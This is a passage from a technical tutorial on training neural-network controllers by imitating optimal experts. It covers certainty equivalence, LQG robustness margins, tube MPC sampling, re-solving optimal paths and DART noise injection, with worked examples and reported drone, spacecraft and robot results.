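Leaving w out of the calculation is sometimes harmless, provided that the result is a feedback law. Take a machine with linear dynamics, x′ = ax + bu + w, where x′ is the next state, and suppose that the cost still to come from x′ is p·x′² for some positive p. Its average over the noise is

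E[p(ax + bu + w)²] = p(ax + bu)² + 2p(ax + bu)E[w] + pE[w²]

If w averages zero and does not depend on the past, the middle term is zero. The last term raises the cost, but u does not affect it. The best action in each state is therefore the same as without noise. This property is called certainty equivalence, which QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* traces to Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957.

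Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, prove certainty equivalence for the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, which has linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, and Gaussian noise in both the motion and the sensors. They also show that the popular description of the principle, "replace every random quantity with its average", is ambiguous. If a random quantity a is also written as b², substituting the average of a gives a different system from substituting the average of b. Their definition avoids this ambiguity by taking the action that would be best if every disturbance were known in advance, then averaging that action over everything the controller cannot know.

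The open-loop plan is still much more sensitive to noise than the feedback law. Suppose random noise adds a variance of σ² to x per unit of time in the one-dimensional problem. The expected cost of the open-loop plan rises by 10σ², because every disturbance carries through uncorrected to the final position, compared with about 0.46σ² under the feedback law.

### What breaks certainty equivalence

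A biased disturbance, such as a steady wind, brings the middle term back. Van de Water and Willems find that when the disturbances are known in advance, the best action is −Fx + L, where F is the usual feedback gain and L is a weighted sum of the disturbances. If the noise is independent and averages zero, L also averages zero. If the wind blows mostly from one side, or each gust lasts for several steps, past observations make some future disturbances more likely than others, and the best action adds a correction to −Fx.

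A feedback law computed without a disturbance can lose a moderate amount of performance when the disturbance occurs. If a drift of 0.1 per unit of time acts on the one-dimensional system, the law computed without the drift brings the state to 0.056 with a cost of 0.049, while a law that allows for the drift brings it to 0.020 with a cost of 0.040. The open-loop plan leaves the state at 1.01, farther from the target than where it started.

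Constraints break the property, but this isn't visible on the undisturbed path. If the speed cannot exceed 0.15, the limit doesn't affect the plan, which needs only 0.099. After the push, the best the system can do is run at 0.15 until the end, which leaves it at 0.255. A controller designed for random pushes would have moved faster than 0.099 from the beginning, to keep some capacity in reserve. Obstacles have the same effect. The shortest route round a pillar touches it, while a route planned for gusts would keep some distance.

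Nonlinear dynamics break the exact result more gently, as long as the noise is small. Gul Mohamed and colleagues multiply the noise by a factor ε and expand the expected cost of a feedback policy as

J₀ + ε²J₁ + ε⁴J₂ + …

J₀ depends only on the planned actions, and J₁ only on those actions and the linear part of the feedback. The paper shows that the best policy computed without noise and the truly best policy have the same J₀ and J₁, so their costs differ only by terms of order ε⁴. Halving the noise cuts the difference to about a sixteenth. An earlier paper by the same group, *T-PFC* (2019), credits Wendell Fleming with the original small-noise result.

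In two one-dimensional tests, re-solving the noise-free problem at every step beat a numerical solution that took the noise into account. An exact solution of the noisy problem would have done at least as well, so the result shows how hard it is to compute averages over noise accurately. The theory also requires smooth dynamics and costs, and Gul Mohamed and colleagues say that it breaks down for legged robots and for cars in tight parking manoeuvres.

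Model error does not average out. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) analyses a controller designed as if an estimated linear model were exact. If the model error is at most ε (which now denotes the size of that error) and ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times ε². The corresponding bound for a design by Dean and colleagues that explicitly guards against model error is proportional to ε. Treating the model as exact is therefore better when the model is good. But the robust design is guaranteed to stabilise the machine under much larger errors, while a controller that treats a poor model as exact may fail to stabilise it at all.

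### Optimal control without a safety margin

The gain margin, a common measure of robustness to model error, is the range of factors by which the real effect of a command can differ from the modelled effect before the loop becomes unstable. In the scalar example of the previous section, where the expert's gain is 0.7, the loop is stable if the motor delivers between about 0.29 and 3.1 times the commanded action.

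Linear-quadratic controllers that measure the full state have a guaranteed stability margin. In continuous time, they remain stable if the control input's real effect is more than half its modelled effect, however large it is. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that there is no such guarantee for LQG controllers, which have to estimate the state from noisy sensors.

His proof is an example with two state variables, one motor and one sensor. Let q be the penalty on deviations relative to control effort, and let σ now stand for the assumed strength of the disturbances. The optimal controller has a feedback gain f = 2 + √(4 + q) and an estimator gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the motor is m times as strong as the model says, the loop is certainly unstable once

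m > 1 + 1/(fd)

With q = σ = 60, both gains are 10, and a motor just over 1% too strong makes the system unstable. Larger values of q and σ shrink this margin towards zero.

The weak point is the estimator, which predicts the effect of every command from the model. If the model has the wrong motor strength, the state estimate is also wrong, and the controller reacts strongly to a deviation that is partly an estimation error. Raising q or σ makes this design more sensitive, although at the time it was a rule of thumb for making designs less sensitive. Doyle showed that optimality guarantees no margin, not that every LQG controller is fragile, so engineers have to check each design separately.

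This matters when choosing an expert to imitate. A network might learn Doyle's controller as a map from past measurements to commands. If its commands were slightly more than 1% too strong, they would have the same effect as the stronger motor, and the loop would be unstable even with a perfect model of the machine.

### Feedback gains around the path

There is a cheap way to extend a planned path to the states beside it. Write x̄(t) and ū(t) for the planned states and actions, and use

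u(t) = ū(t) + K(t)(x(t) − x̄(t))

where the matrix K(t) converts a deviation into a correction. On the path itself, the correction is zero.

The gains come from a backward pass along the path. At each step, let A and B describe how the next state responds to small changes in the state and the action, and let Q and R be the curvature of the cost with respect to each. P is the curvature of the value function. It starts as the curvature of the final cost, and each earlier step uses the following step's value, P′:

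K = −(R + BᵀP′B)⁻¹BᵀP′A

P = Q + AᵀP′A − Kᵀ(R + BᵀP′B)K + C

The term C accounts for the curvature of the dynamics, weighted by the co-state. (If the effect of an action depends on the state, K needs a similar term.) Differential dynamic programming (DDP), the subject of a 1970 book by David Jacobson and David Mayne, keeps C. The iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), a faster variant, drops it. In *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Parunandi and colleagues (2020) found that gains computed without C performed about as well in practice.

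The older method of neighbouring extremals uses Pontryagin's conditions to derive the same gains as DDP. It solves those conditions to first order in a small displacement of the state to find how the optimal path would change.

In effect, the backward pass solves the HJB equation only close to the path. For a drone with 12 state variables and four motors, the gain matrix K has 48 entries per time step, whereas the full solution has 4 × 10²⁷ grid points. In the one-dimensional problem, the correction is exact because the true feedback law is linear. At t = 5 the gain is −10/51, and adding −10/51 × 0.5 to the planned −0.099 gives −0.197, the same value as the feedback law.

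On a nonlinear machine, the error in the corrected action grows roughly with the square of the deviation. *T-PFC* puts the resulting loss in performance at order ε³, where ε is the scale of the noise, and Wang and colleagues improve this to ε⁴ if the controller also re-plans after large deviations. These results describe how fast the loss shrinks as the noise goes to zero, but not how far a particular machine can deviate before the gains stop working. That distance has to be measured in tests.

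Gul Mohamed and colleagues tested a planned path with feedback gains on a simulated car-like robot, with ε as the noise level relative to the average planned command. Below about ε = 0.4, the average cost with the gains alone was nearly as low as with re-planning at every step. With more noise, the average cost rose, and the spread between runs rose faster. Computing a new path and new gains whenever the running cost deviated from the plan by more than 20% restored the performance of re-planning at every step.

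Re-planning is not always fast enough to correct for a disturbance. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, it took half a second on average for a pole balanced on a cart, 25 seconds for a swimming fish and 90 seconds for a six-link swimmer. Those times are from 2020 and include estimating the dynamics from simulated runs, so a modern computer with an explicit model of the dynamics would be faster.

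In some places, the gains cannot properly correct even a small deviation. Izzo and colleagues stress that the optimal action is often a discontinuous function of the state. For example, a spacecraft minimizing propellant use typically has its engine either fully on or off. After a small deviation, the best response is to switch the engine slightly earlier or later, and a correction proportional to the deviation cannot produce that change in timing.

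The planned path can also become the wrong one to follow when there are two routes to the goal. If a smooth hill of high cost lies exactly between the start and the goal, the routes to its left and right have equal cost. Gains computed for the left-hand route will steer a machine back to the left even after a gust has carried it to where the right-hand route is shorter. This example is also a counterexample to the argument by Gul Mohamed and colleagues that, with smooth dynamics and costs and no limits on the action, a path that satisfies Pontryagin's conditions is the only best path from its start.

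Where the gains are valid, they specify how the action should change with the state, which an undisturbed demonstration does not show. For a state displaced from the path by a small δ, the action is ū + Kδ, so a recovery example takes one matrix multiplication to compute. Sampling methods cover the region around the path with such examples, or by solving the control problem again from displaced states. A tube around the path can be used to set how far out the samples need to go.

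## Computing corrective actions around a planned path

An engineer can use feedback gains to label any state near a planned path with a corrective action, but still has to choose which states to label. A network learns little about gusts from states too close to the path, while the linear correction is inaccurate for states too far out, and the machine may never reach them. With a model of the machine, the engineer can choose states by calculating the region that gusts can push it into, simulating the machine under a partly trained network to see where it ends up, or running optimal paths backwards from the goal.

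### Sampling inside a tube

Calculating the region requires a limit on the size of the disturbance. Suppose that no gust moves the scalar system by more than 0.01 per step. Under the expert, its deviation follows

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), with |w| ≤ 0.01

If the deviation is at most 0.02 now, the next one is at most 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.02. A system that starts between −0.02 and 0.02 therefore never leaves that interval, whatever the order of the gusts. The tube is this interval around each point of the planned path. The expert's actions at its two edges are −0.014 and 0.014, and adding these two examples to an undisturbed recording determines the gain to be 0.7.

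A machine with several state variables needs a set Z in place of the interval. If the dynamics are x(t+1) = Ax + Bu + w and K is the feedback gain, then (A + BK)z + w must lie in Z for every z in Z and every disturbance w within the bound. Mayne, Seron and Raković used such sets in 2005 to design robust tube MPC. At each step, this controller plans as if there were no disturbance, then adds the feedback correction K(x − x̄) to the planned action ū, where x̄ is the planned state. The plan keeps a margin from every limit to leave room for the corrections. If the scalar system's motor can deliver at most 0.05, the plan may use only 0.036, because corrections can take up to 0.014. A plan that passes a wall stays at least 0.02 away from it.

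In *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC* (Tagliabue, Kim and colleagues, 2021), this controller is the expert, and each of its demonstrations supplies many more examples than the drone flies. At every step the controller has already computed x̄, ū and K. For any other state x⁺ in the tube, the corrective action is

u⁺ = ū + K(x⁺ − x̄)

and nobody has to take the drone to x⁺ to record it. Adding samples from around a planner's path was not new, since Levine and Koltun's guided policy search had done so in 2013. But its samples did not depend on the size of the disturbances that the machine would meet.

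Tagliabue and How's *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC using Imitation* (2023) tested the method more fully. They put a box around the tube and sampled either the centre of each face or every corner. Their drone model has eight state variables (position, velocity and two tilt angles), so the faces give 16 extra examples per time step and the corners give 256. All of these lie on the surface of the box, where only the worst gusts would take the drone. They sized the box by simulating the linear model under random disturbances and measuring how far it strayed. A harsher sequence of gusts than any they simulated could push the drone further, so the guarantee is weaker than in the scalar example.

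In the main simulated test, the drone flew a seven-second figure of eight. The expert's tube allowed for forces of up to 35% of the drone's weight, and the test applied wind-like forces of 25 to 30%. A run counted as a success if the drone stayed within its state limits throughout.

| Training data for behaviour cloning | Success in wind |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations in still air | 0% |
| the same, plus examples interpolated between recorded ones | 0% |
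| the same, plus samples from a region 5% the size of the tube | 53.5% |
| Demonstrations with random disturbances | 98.7% |
| Demonstrations in still air, plus face centres of the tube | 99.9% |
| Demonstrations in still air, plus corners of the tube | 100% |

The first four rows are averages after 20 to 30 demonstrations, so plain cloning failed even with plenty of data. Interpolation did not help either, presumably because it adds examples only between states that the demonstrations cover. With tube samples, the policy succeeded after a single demonstration, whereas training with random disturbances first reached full success after 15.

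The main advantage over random disturbances is therefore that fewer demonstrations are needed, since the final success rates differ by about one percentage point. The drone can also fly in still air while the computer records, which helps because applying random forces to a real drone is awkward. Both methods were set up with the test winds in mind, since the tube covered those winds and the random disturbances came from the same range.

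The 53.5% for the narrow region shows why the samples should reach the edge of the tube. Larger errors in the fitted action are acceptable for samples farther from the path. In the scalar system, the acceptable error is 0.01 at the edge of the tube but only 0.0005 at 5% of the distance from the path to the edge. A network always has some fitting error, and close to the path that error can prevent it from learning the gain.

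The corners gave almost no benefit over the face centres and raised training time from 3.8 to 114 seconds, so Tagliabue and How used the face centres in their flights.

A policy trained from one simulated demonstration flew a real drone in a figure of eight at up to 3.4 metres per second through the wind from three leaf blowers. In an earlier hovering test by Tagliabue and colleagues, a leaf blower pushed the drone well away from its position but did not destabilise it. The method also worked with a single demonstration from a real drone in a calm laboratory. The resulting policy flew a circle with a drag board or a hanging load, although the demonstration included neither.

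These flights also show an error that tube samples do not remove. When the aircraft carried a hanging 250-gram load, the tube MPC expert flew the circle an average of 56 centimetres from its reference height, compared with 16 centimetres without the load. The network stayed within about 9 centimetres of the expert's height, so it reproduced most of the expert's error. Under this kind of feedback, a constant extra weight leaves a constant offset, as the worn motor did in the opening example. In simulation, an MPC that estimated the disturbance and updated its model tracked the path more accurately than tube MPC but was worse at staying within the limits.

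Keeping a margin from a position limit increases tracking error even in calm air. On a circle close to the limit, tube MPC had a horizontal error of 27 centimetres, compared with 15 for ordinary MPC. However, unlike ordinary MPC, tube MPC stayed within the limit when the drone carried the load in wind.

### Labelling a flip

A flip takes the drone far from hovering, where a single linear model no longer describes its motion, so Tagliabue and How use a nonlinear version of tube MPC. One program plans the whole flip in advance, and a second re-plans at every step to keep the drone close to that plan. Labelling a sample exactly would require running the second program again from that sample. Instead, once per time step, they compute the derivative of the second program's first action with respect to the drone's state and use it as K in the labelling formula.

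Like other linear corrections, these labels become less accurate farther from the path. The derivative is also valid only while the same constraints remain active. A constraint is active when the solution is at the limit it sets, for example when a propeller is at full thrust. In the one-dimensional problem with a speed limit, clipping the linear answer at the limit is enough, but on a drone, one saturated propeller changes the best commands for the other propellers and for later steps.

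Tagliabue and How describe a remedy that keeps the constraints and solves a small optimisation problem for each sample, but they used the plain derivative in the flip experiments. They also planned the flip with tightened thrust limits, which left the second program some thrust in reserve for corrections. This presumably kept most of the samples away from the limits.

In simulated wind forces of up to 30% of the drone's weight, every version with tube samples succeeded in all its test flips after one demonstration. Training with random disturbances, combined with DAgger, reached a 97% success rate after 100 demonstrations and 99% after 200.

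Sampling from a wider region improved success in wind but reduced accuracy in still air. With 100 samples per step from the whole tube, the cloned policy completed every windy flip, but its cost in still air differed from the expert's by 291%. With 100 samples from the narrow region, the gap was 9%, but the policy failed in a tenth of the windy flips. Adding a second demonstration without added samples reduced the 291% gap to 57%, and success in wind stayed at 100%. The approximate labels apparently taught the policy to stay near the path, and the exact actions from the second demonstration made it more accurate there. A policy trained in under 100 seconds on two demonstrations completed the flip on a real drone.

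### Solving again from the states the network reaches

Exact labels away from the path require a new solution of the control problem from each off-path state. Since every solution takes time, it makes sense to start from states that the network will actually visit. Zhang and colleagues, whose one-dimensional problem the previous section used, do this in rounds:

1. Solve the problem from N starting states and train a network on the resulting paths.
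2. Run the network from the same starting states, but stop at a time t₁, before its errors have grown large.
3. Solve the problem again from each state it has reached, from t₁ to the end. Replace the training data after t₁ with the new paths and train a new network.
4. Repeat with later stopping times until the end of the task.

Each solution labels every state on the rest of its path, and later solutions take less computation because less of the task remains. If the first network ran to the end, it would drift into states that a better network never visits, where labels would be of little use. Zhang and colleagues suggest stopping when the network's states begin to move quickly away from the training data.

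They prove the benefit for the one-dimensional problem, with T again the length of the task. In the proof, the solver is slightly inaccurate. It adds a constant error εZ to the best velocity on each path, where ε sets the scale and Z is a random number with mean m and variance σ². The learner already has the right gain and has to learn only an offset that may vary with time. Ordinary sampling solves NT paths from time 0 and has an expected excess cost of

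(T² + 1)(m² + σ²/(NT))ε²

Solving again after every unit of time also takes NT solutions, but its expected excess cost is at most

3(m² + σ²/N)ε²

With T = 10, N = 100, ε = 0.1, m = 0.1 and σ = 1, the optimal cost from a starting position of 1 is about 0.0099. Ordinary sampling adds 0.0111, which more than doubles the cost, while solving again adds at most 0.0006, or about 6%.

The difference comes from how the solver's errors accumulate. With ordinary sampling, the learner copies the solver's average velocity error and ends up T times as far off, which the squared penalty on the final position turns into a factor of T². When the solver starts from where the network has drifted, its solution corrects for that drift, so only the last round's error reaches the end in full.

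The growth with T² comes from the systematic part of the error, m. If the solver's errors average to zero, the excess cost of ordinary sampling grows only roughly in proportion to T for a fixed N. The proof also assumes that the learner already has the right gain, so it does not show that the method helps a network learn how to respond to a deviation. In simulations where the learner also had to find the gain, solving again still did better.

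In a more realistic test, a simulated drone with 12 state variables had 16 seconds to land with as little control effort as possible. It started 20 to 40 metres up and up to 40 metres away along each horizontal axis. Zhang and colleagues trained the first network on 500 optimal paths, then computed new optimal paths from the states that the networks reached at 10 and 14 seconds.

| Landing policy | Solutions used | Average cost relative to the optimum |
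|---|---|---|
| First network | 500 | 16.43 |
| After solving again at 10 seconds | 1,000 | 3.69 |
| After solving again at 14 seconds | 1,500 | 1.17 |
| Ordinary sampling | 1,500 | 2.15 |

Each ratio was capped at 20, so the first network's true average may be higher. In one landing, the cost fell from 3,296 to 120 and then to 6.69, close to the optimum of 6.32.

Three other methods that trained on the same number of paths but favoured difficult starting states averaged between 1.45 and 1.94. The best of them also needed more solutions, because it solved two problems for every path it added. A single round at 14 seconds gave 1.36 with only 1,000 solutions. For this task, adding data late in the landing was more useful than choosing better starting states.

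The results were similar for a simulated robot arm with seven joints that had to reach a target in 0.8 seconds. Tripling the number of ordinary paths from 300 to 900 lowered the average cost ratio only from 1.92 to 1.89. After two rounds of solving again, the ratio was between 1.07 and 1.15, depending on the stopping times. The ratio was capped at 2 here, so the averages for ordinary sampling don't show how bad its worst runs were.

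DAgger, which in this setting recomputes solutions from states along the network's entire run, did about as well on both tasks. On a longer arm movement, its average ratio was between 1.63 and 1.93, compared with 1.36 for the method that stops early. But the early-stopping method's results also varied on this movement, and the best of its five trained policies had a ratio of 1.02.

These tests exposed the networks to their own errors and, in some runs, to noise in the measured state, but not to gusts or pushes. The noise made all the controllers worse, but the policies trained on re-solved trajectories remained the best in the landing test. The networks would probably also resist small pushes to some extent, although a push can take the drone to states that its own errors never would.

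### Running optimal paths backwards

Most of the work in solving Pontryagin's conditions is searching for the right starting co-state. This search is unnecessary if the starting state does not matter. An engineer can then choose values that satisfy the end conditions and integrate the equations backwards in time. The whole resulting trajectory satisfies Pontryagin's conditions, so every state on it can serve as a training example.

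The one-dimensional problem shows how this works. Its end condition is λ = 2x(T), and the best velocity is −Tλ/2. Choosing a final position z therefore fixes the velocity at −Tz, and integrating backwards gives

x(t) = z(T(T − t) + 1)

With T = 10 and z = 0.0197, the path starts at 1.99 and passes through 1.005 at t = 5, with a velocity of −0.197. This velocity is the corrective action that the pushed system needed in the previous section, and computing it required no search.

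Izzo and Öztürk call the method backward generation of optimal examples. Their spacecraft may arrive anywhere on Venus's orbit, at any time and with any remaining mass. On arrival, two of the co-states and the Hamiltonian must therefore be zero. Starting from one solved trajectory, they change the other final co-states and the final mass by random amounts. They then solve one equation with one unknown to find the arrival point on the orbit where the Hamiltonian is zero again, and integrate backwards from there.

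A conventional solution took minutes, so a million of them would have taken years without parallel computing. Backward generation produced a million trajectories in about six hours. It succeeded in 86% of attempts with the smallest random changes and 41% with the largest. A network trained on this kind of data steered the simulated spacecraft to Venus's orbit using about 2% more propellant than the optimum.

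In *Neural representation of a time optimal, constant acceleration rendezvous*, Izzo and Origer (2022) made the method even faster. Their spacecraft flies from the asteroid belt to a body on a circular orbit in the shortest possible time. They multiply the cost by a constant that they can always set to make the Hamiltonian zero, which removes the one remaining equation. From one solved trajectory, they generated 200,000 others, containing 20 million training examples, in under a minute of computing time.

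Their first set of paths was very narrow near the target, so a small deviation late in the flight took the spacecraft outside the training data. The one-dimensional problem has the same weakness. The final positions have to vary by about 0.01 in each direction to cover a push of 0.5 at t = 5, but by 0.25 to cover the same push at t = 9.9. The paths for the later push start up to 25 units from the goal. A good controller brings different starting states together, so its paths spread apart when run backwards.

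Izzo and Origer changed the final co-states by up to 0.1% for half of the training paths and by up to 8% for the other half. Some paths in the second group strayed far from the original trajectory, but they were important for successful training, probably because they added data near the target. The trained network's thrust direction was wrong by 0.59 degrees on average. The network still brought the spacecraft to within 500,000 kilometres of the target, with a relative speed of around 100 metres per second, and the best cases ended below 20 metres per second. The test flights began inside the region that the training paths covered and included no disturbances.

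Backward generation gives little control over where the paths begin. To get examples from a particular displaced state, an engineer has to generate many paths and hope that some pass close to it, or solve the problem from that state in the ordinary way. Izzo and colleagues add that the method does not work for problems where solvers based on Pontryagin's conditions fail.

Some labels may also be wrong, because Pontryagin's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal path. In the earlier example of a hill between the start and the goal, a path around the left side can satisfy the conditions even from a state where the right side is shorter. Two backward paths can then pass through almost the same state with different actions, and a network that averages them may steer into the hill. Izzo and Origer restarted their search many times without finding a second solution to their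 original problem, but they note that ruling one out mathematically is hard.

### Wrong bounds and wrong models

The methods differ in what they require and in which states they cover.

| Method | Requirements besides a model | Work for new labels | States covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube sampling | A bound on the disturbance and feedback gains | One matrix multiplication per state | Those that bounded disturbances can reach |
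| Solving again | A solver that works from displaced states | One solution per path | Those that the network reaches in simulation |
| Backward generation | One solved path and its end conditions | One integration per path | Those on the backward paths |

A tube is valid only if disturbances stay within the bound used to compute it. If the scalar system meets gusts of 0.02 instead of 0.01, its deviation can reach 0.04, but the labeled data covers deviations only up to 0.02. A linear rule would still give the right action beyond 0.02, but a network's output outside its training data can be wrong in any direction. The margin from the wall would also be too small.

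Setting a very large bound to be safe does not work either, because corrections in the scalar system can reach 1.4 times the bound. If the motor can deliver 0.05, a bound of 0.036 reserves all of it for corrections and leaves nothing for the planned motion.

Errors in the model affect all the labels at once. Suppose the scalar system grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, but the model uses 1.2. With the expert's gain of 0.7, deviations still shrink, but gusts of 0.01 can now push them to 0.05. If the true factor is 1.8, deviations grow by 10% per step under the expert's gain, and more labels would only make the network copy that gain more exactly.

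Tube methods can allow for some model error by treating it as an additional disturbance, as Tagliabue and How do with the errors of their linear model. For a true factor of up to 1.5, the calculation gives a tube of ±0.05, and the samples then extend far enough. For a factor of 1.8 it gives no tube, so the engineer learns of the problem before the machine moves. In a separate simulated test with the wrong air drag, tube sampling reached full success after one demonstration. Plain cloning also reached it, after 18 demonstrations, so the mismatch was evidently mild.

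The other two methods have no such check because their calculations leave out the disturbance. Izzo and colleagues report that many cloned spacecraft controllers have become unstable after leaving their training data. They warn that strong disturbances can cause this even when the data set is large enough.

All three methods also need an expert defined by equations. A human pilot cannot supply the gain matrix K or solve the task again from thousands of displaced states, so recovery data from people has to come from demonstrations in which the machine actually leaves its path.

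## Adding noise while the expert demonstrates

A simple way to make a machine leave its path during a demonstration is to disturb the expert's commands. At every step the expert chooses an action for the current state, a computer adds a small random amount to it, and the machine carries out the sum. The machine drifts off course, the expert steers it back, and the recording gains an example of recovery. If z(t) is random with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ now sets the size of the noise, the machine moves to

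x(t+1) = f(x(t), π*(x(t)) + σz(t))

The recording stores the state x(t) with the action π*(x(t)) that the expert intended, leaving out the noise.

In the scalar system, where the expert uses u = −0.7x, recording the noisy action would give the label −0.7x + σz, so a typical label would be wrong by about σ. The noise also spreads the states by about 1.15σ. A straight line fitted to N such examples therefore has a typical gain error of about 0.87/√N, which is 0.087 for 100 examples. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 7,500 examples. Stronger noise does not help, because it increases the spread of the states and the label errors by the same factor. If the labels are recorded without the noise, one example off the path determines the gain exactly.

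A neural network can do worse than a straight-line fit because it is flexible enough to match individual wrong labels. Zhang, Pfrommer, Simchowitz and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. At their highest noise level, each of the runner's six motor commands was off by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on the noisy commands failed badly, while training on the commands the expert intended in equally noisy runs improved the policy.

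### Fitting the noise to the learner's errors

The machine stays close to its path if the noise is too small, but too much noise can ruin the demonstration. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), which Laskey and colleagues published in 2017, sets the noise to resemble the mistakes the trained policy will make.

The justification for adding noise is a bound on the effect of distribution shift. If each step's error lies between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total error over T steps on its own runs differs from its expected total error on the noisy expert's runs by at most T√(D/2). D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of runs, and it is large when the noisy expert would be unlikely to produce the learner's runs. Without noise, D is infinite as soon as the learner makes any error, because the expert never takes the learner's action. Gaussian noise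 makes D finite, which improves the bound but does not guarantee a better policy.

If e(x) = π(x) − π*(x) is the learner's error in state x, the noise that makes its actions most likely has the covariance

Σ = average of e(x)e(x)ᵀ

If a policy's steering is typically wrong by 0.02 and its throttle by 0.005, DART adds noise of those sizes and matches any correlation between the two errors.

The final policy does not exist when the demonstrations begin, so DART works in rounds. In each round, it collects demonstrations, trains a policy, measures the policy's error e on recorded states and updates the noise. The policy usually makes larger errors in the states it reaches itself than in the recorded ones, so an engineer can also scale up the noise covariance Σ to match a guess at the final policy's error.

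Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four walking and running tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with a trained network as the expert. They kept only 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration to make imitation harder. On all four tasks, DART matched DAgger, in which the expert labels states that the learner reaches. Behaviour cloning did worse on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, DART took a third of DAgger's computing time, mainly because DAgger retrained its policy after every demonstration. A version of DAgger that retrained less often was faster but did much worse on Humanoid.

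During data collection on the simulated humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by 5%, whereas the partly trained policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. A real robot that performed that poorly could fall.

The shape of the noise may matter less than its size. When Laskey and colleagues scaled random covariance matrices to a suitable total variance, the resulting policies could match DART. Much larger or smaller noise sharply increased the error, and untuned noise with a variance of 1 in every direction did badly. DART's practical advantage is therefore that it estimates a suitable size, which an engineer would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

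The real-robot test used a Toyota robot that had to push household objects aside to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Success meant identifying the bottle and clearing a path to it, after which a fixed motion plan handled the grasp. Four people each gave 10 undisturbed demonstrations, then 30 more for each method. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 49% of tests. DART succeeded in 79% when the noise had three times the measured error variance, and in 72% when it had six times. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the human operators. They report the better result as a 62% average gain over behaviour cloning, a relative figure equivalent to 30 percentage points.

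### Noise with human operators

DART's analysis assumes that the expert responds in the same way with or without noise. A program does, but a person may become tired, overcorrect or change strategy. People also often have several good ways to do a task, which makes the noise harder to estimate.

*Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (Oh, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) used demonstrations in which a person guided a robot arm to sweep two objects off a table in either order. The method fitted the policy and the noise together, and the policy could represent several good actions in the same state. After ten demonstrations, it succeeded in 91% of 100 tests, compared with 51% for the same kind of policy trained without noise.

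Policies that could represent only one action per state succeeded in 7% of tests without noise in the demonstrations and 18% with it. Such a policy averages the motions towards the two objects and may reach neither, and recovery examples could not compensate for this. In a simulated version, the averaging also raised the estimated error, so the method added too much noise.

Inconsistent demonstrations cause a similar problem. In *Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* (Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022), a simulated excavator learned from some runs that dug to a good depth and others that were too shallow. A policy cannot match both, so its measured error stayed high and DART kept increasing the noise. The excavator began to oscillate dangerously, which made the next demonstrations worse. The noise did not keep growing when only the good runs were used. Tahara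 and colleagues solved the problem by keeping all the runs but giving more weight to those that moved more soil. The method also worked when two people operated a scale-model excavator.

*Disturbance Injection under Partial Automation* (Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues, 2023) measured the burden on operators. Three people used a robot arm to scoop plastic beads into a container. In some versions of the task, the arm moved automatically between the scooping and dumping areas, and the computer added noise only to the parts that people controlled. The operators rated mental demand and frustration from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

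| Demonstration method | Mental demand | Frustration | Manual steps | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual, DART noise | 4.3 | 4.3 | 296 | 7% |
| Partly automated, no noise | 2.3 | 1.6 | 149 | 13% |
| Partly automated, fitted noise | 2.3 | 2.7 | 158 | 87% |

The last two rows show the effect of adding noise when automation is already present. Policy success rose from 13% to 87%, while average frustration rose by about one point and mental demand stayed the same. It is unclear how much noise contributed to the high burden ratings in the first row, because the operators did not try a fully manual version without it. These figures are rough because they come from only three operators and five tests of each policy.

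*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* avoids this burden by estimating DART-style noise from recorded runs and a simulator, so the expert can give undisturbed demonstrations.

### Where the noise sends the machine

DART's bound compares whole distributions of runs, but does not show which recovery examples a learner needs. Zhang and colleagues answer this by linearising the motion around the expert's path. Let δ be the deviation from that path, A and B the effects of small changes in the state and the action on the next state, and K the slope of the expert's policy. Then

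δ(t+1) ≈ (A + BK)δ(t) + Bσz(t)

If A, B and K are constant, the noise spreads the states with a covariance of about σ²W, where

W = BBᵀ + (A + BK)BBᵀ(A + BK)ᵀ + (A + BK)²BBᵀ((A + BK)²)ᵀ + …

with one term for each past step. W is the controllability Gramian of the machine under the expert's control, and measures how far random actions move the state in each direction. When A, B and K change along the path, products of the matrices from successive steps replace the powers.

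In the scalar system, B is 1 and A + BK is 0.5, so W is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, which sums to 4/3. The variance of the states is therefore 4/3 times the noise variance, and their standard deviation is about 1.15σ.

With several state variables, the spread differs by direction. Suppose the expert leaves 90% of a deviation in one direction after each step but only 50% in another, and noise enters both equally. The variances settle at about 5.3σ² and 1.3σ², so the recording contains larger deviations in the direction that the expert corrects slowly. Mistakes also build up most in that direction, where a constant action error e eventually produces a deviation of 10e, compared with 2e in the other.

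Policy errors and the added noise both affect the machine through its actions, so, to first order, small policy errors cannot push it in any direction that the noise cannot reach. Zhang and colleagues prove that the learner therefore does not need examples in every direction, although a common requirement in control theory would demand them. If the learner acts accurately enough after small deviations in the reachable directions, the smaller deviations that nonlinear motion causes in other directions remain under control.

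For the scalar system, the policy is accurate enough if its action error is at most 0.5ε for every deviation up to ε. Even if the error always increases the deviation, the next deviation is at most 0.5ε + 0.5ε = ε, so the system stays within that range.

The Gramian describes how errors grow under the expert's control, which can differ from how they grow under the learner's. In the first of the two systems with identical demonstrations, errors in p vanish under the expert but grow under a learner that ignores p. Action noise gives p a variance of σ² and q a variance of 1.04σ². The direction in which the learner's errors grow therefore varies slightly less than the other, but still enough to reveal how the expert responds to p.

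### From exponential growth to a factor of T

Zhang and colleagues use this argument to prove that noisy demonstrations can prevent exponential error growth, even on a machine that is unstable by itself. When half of the demonstrations contain noise and half do not,

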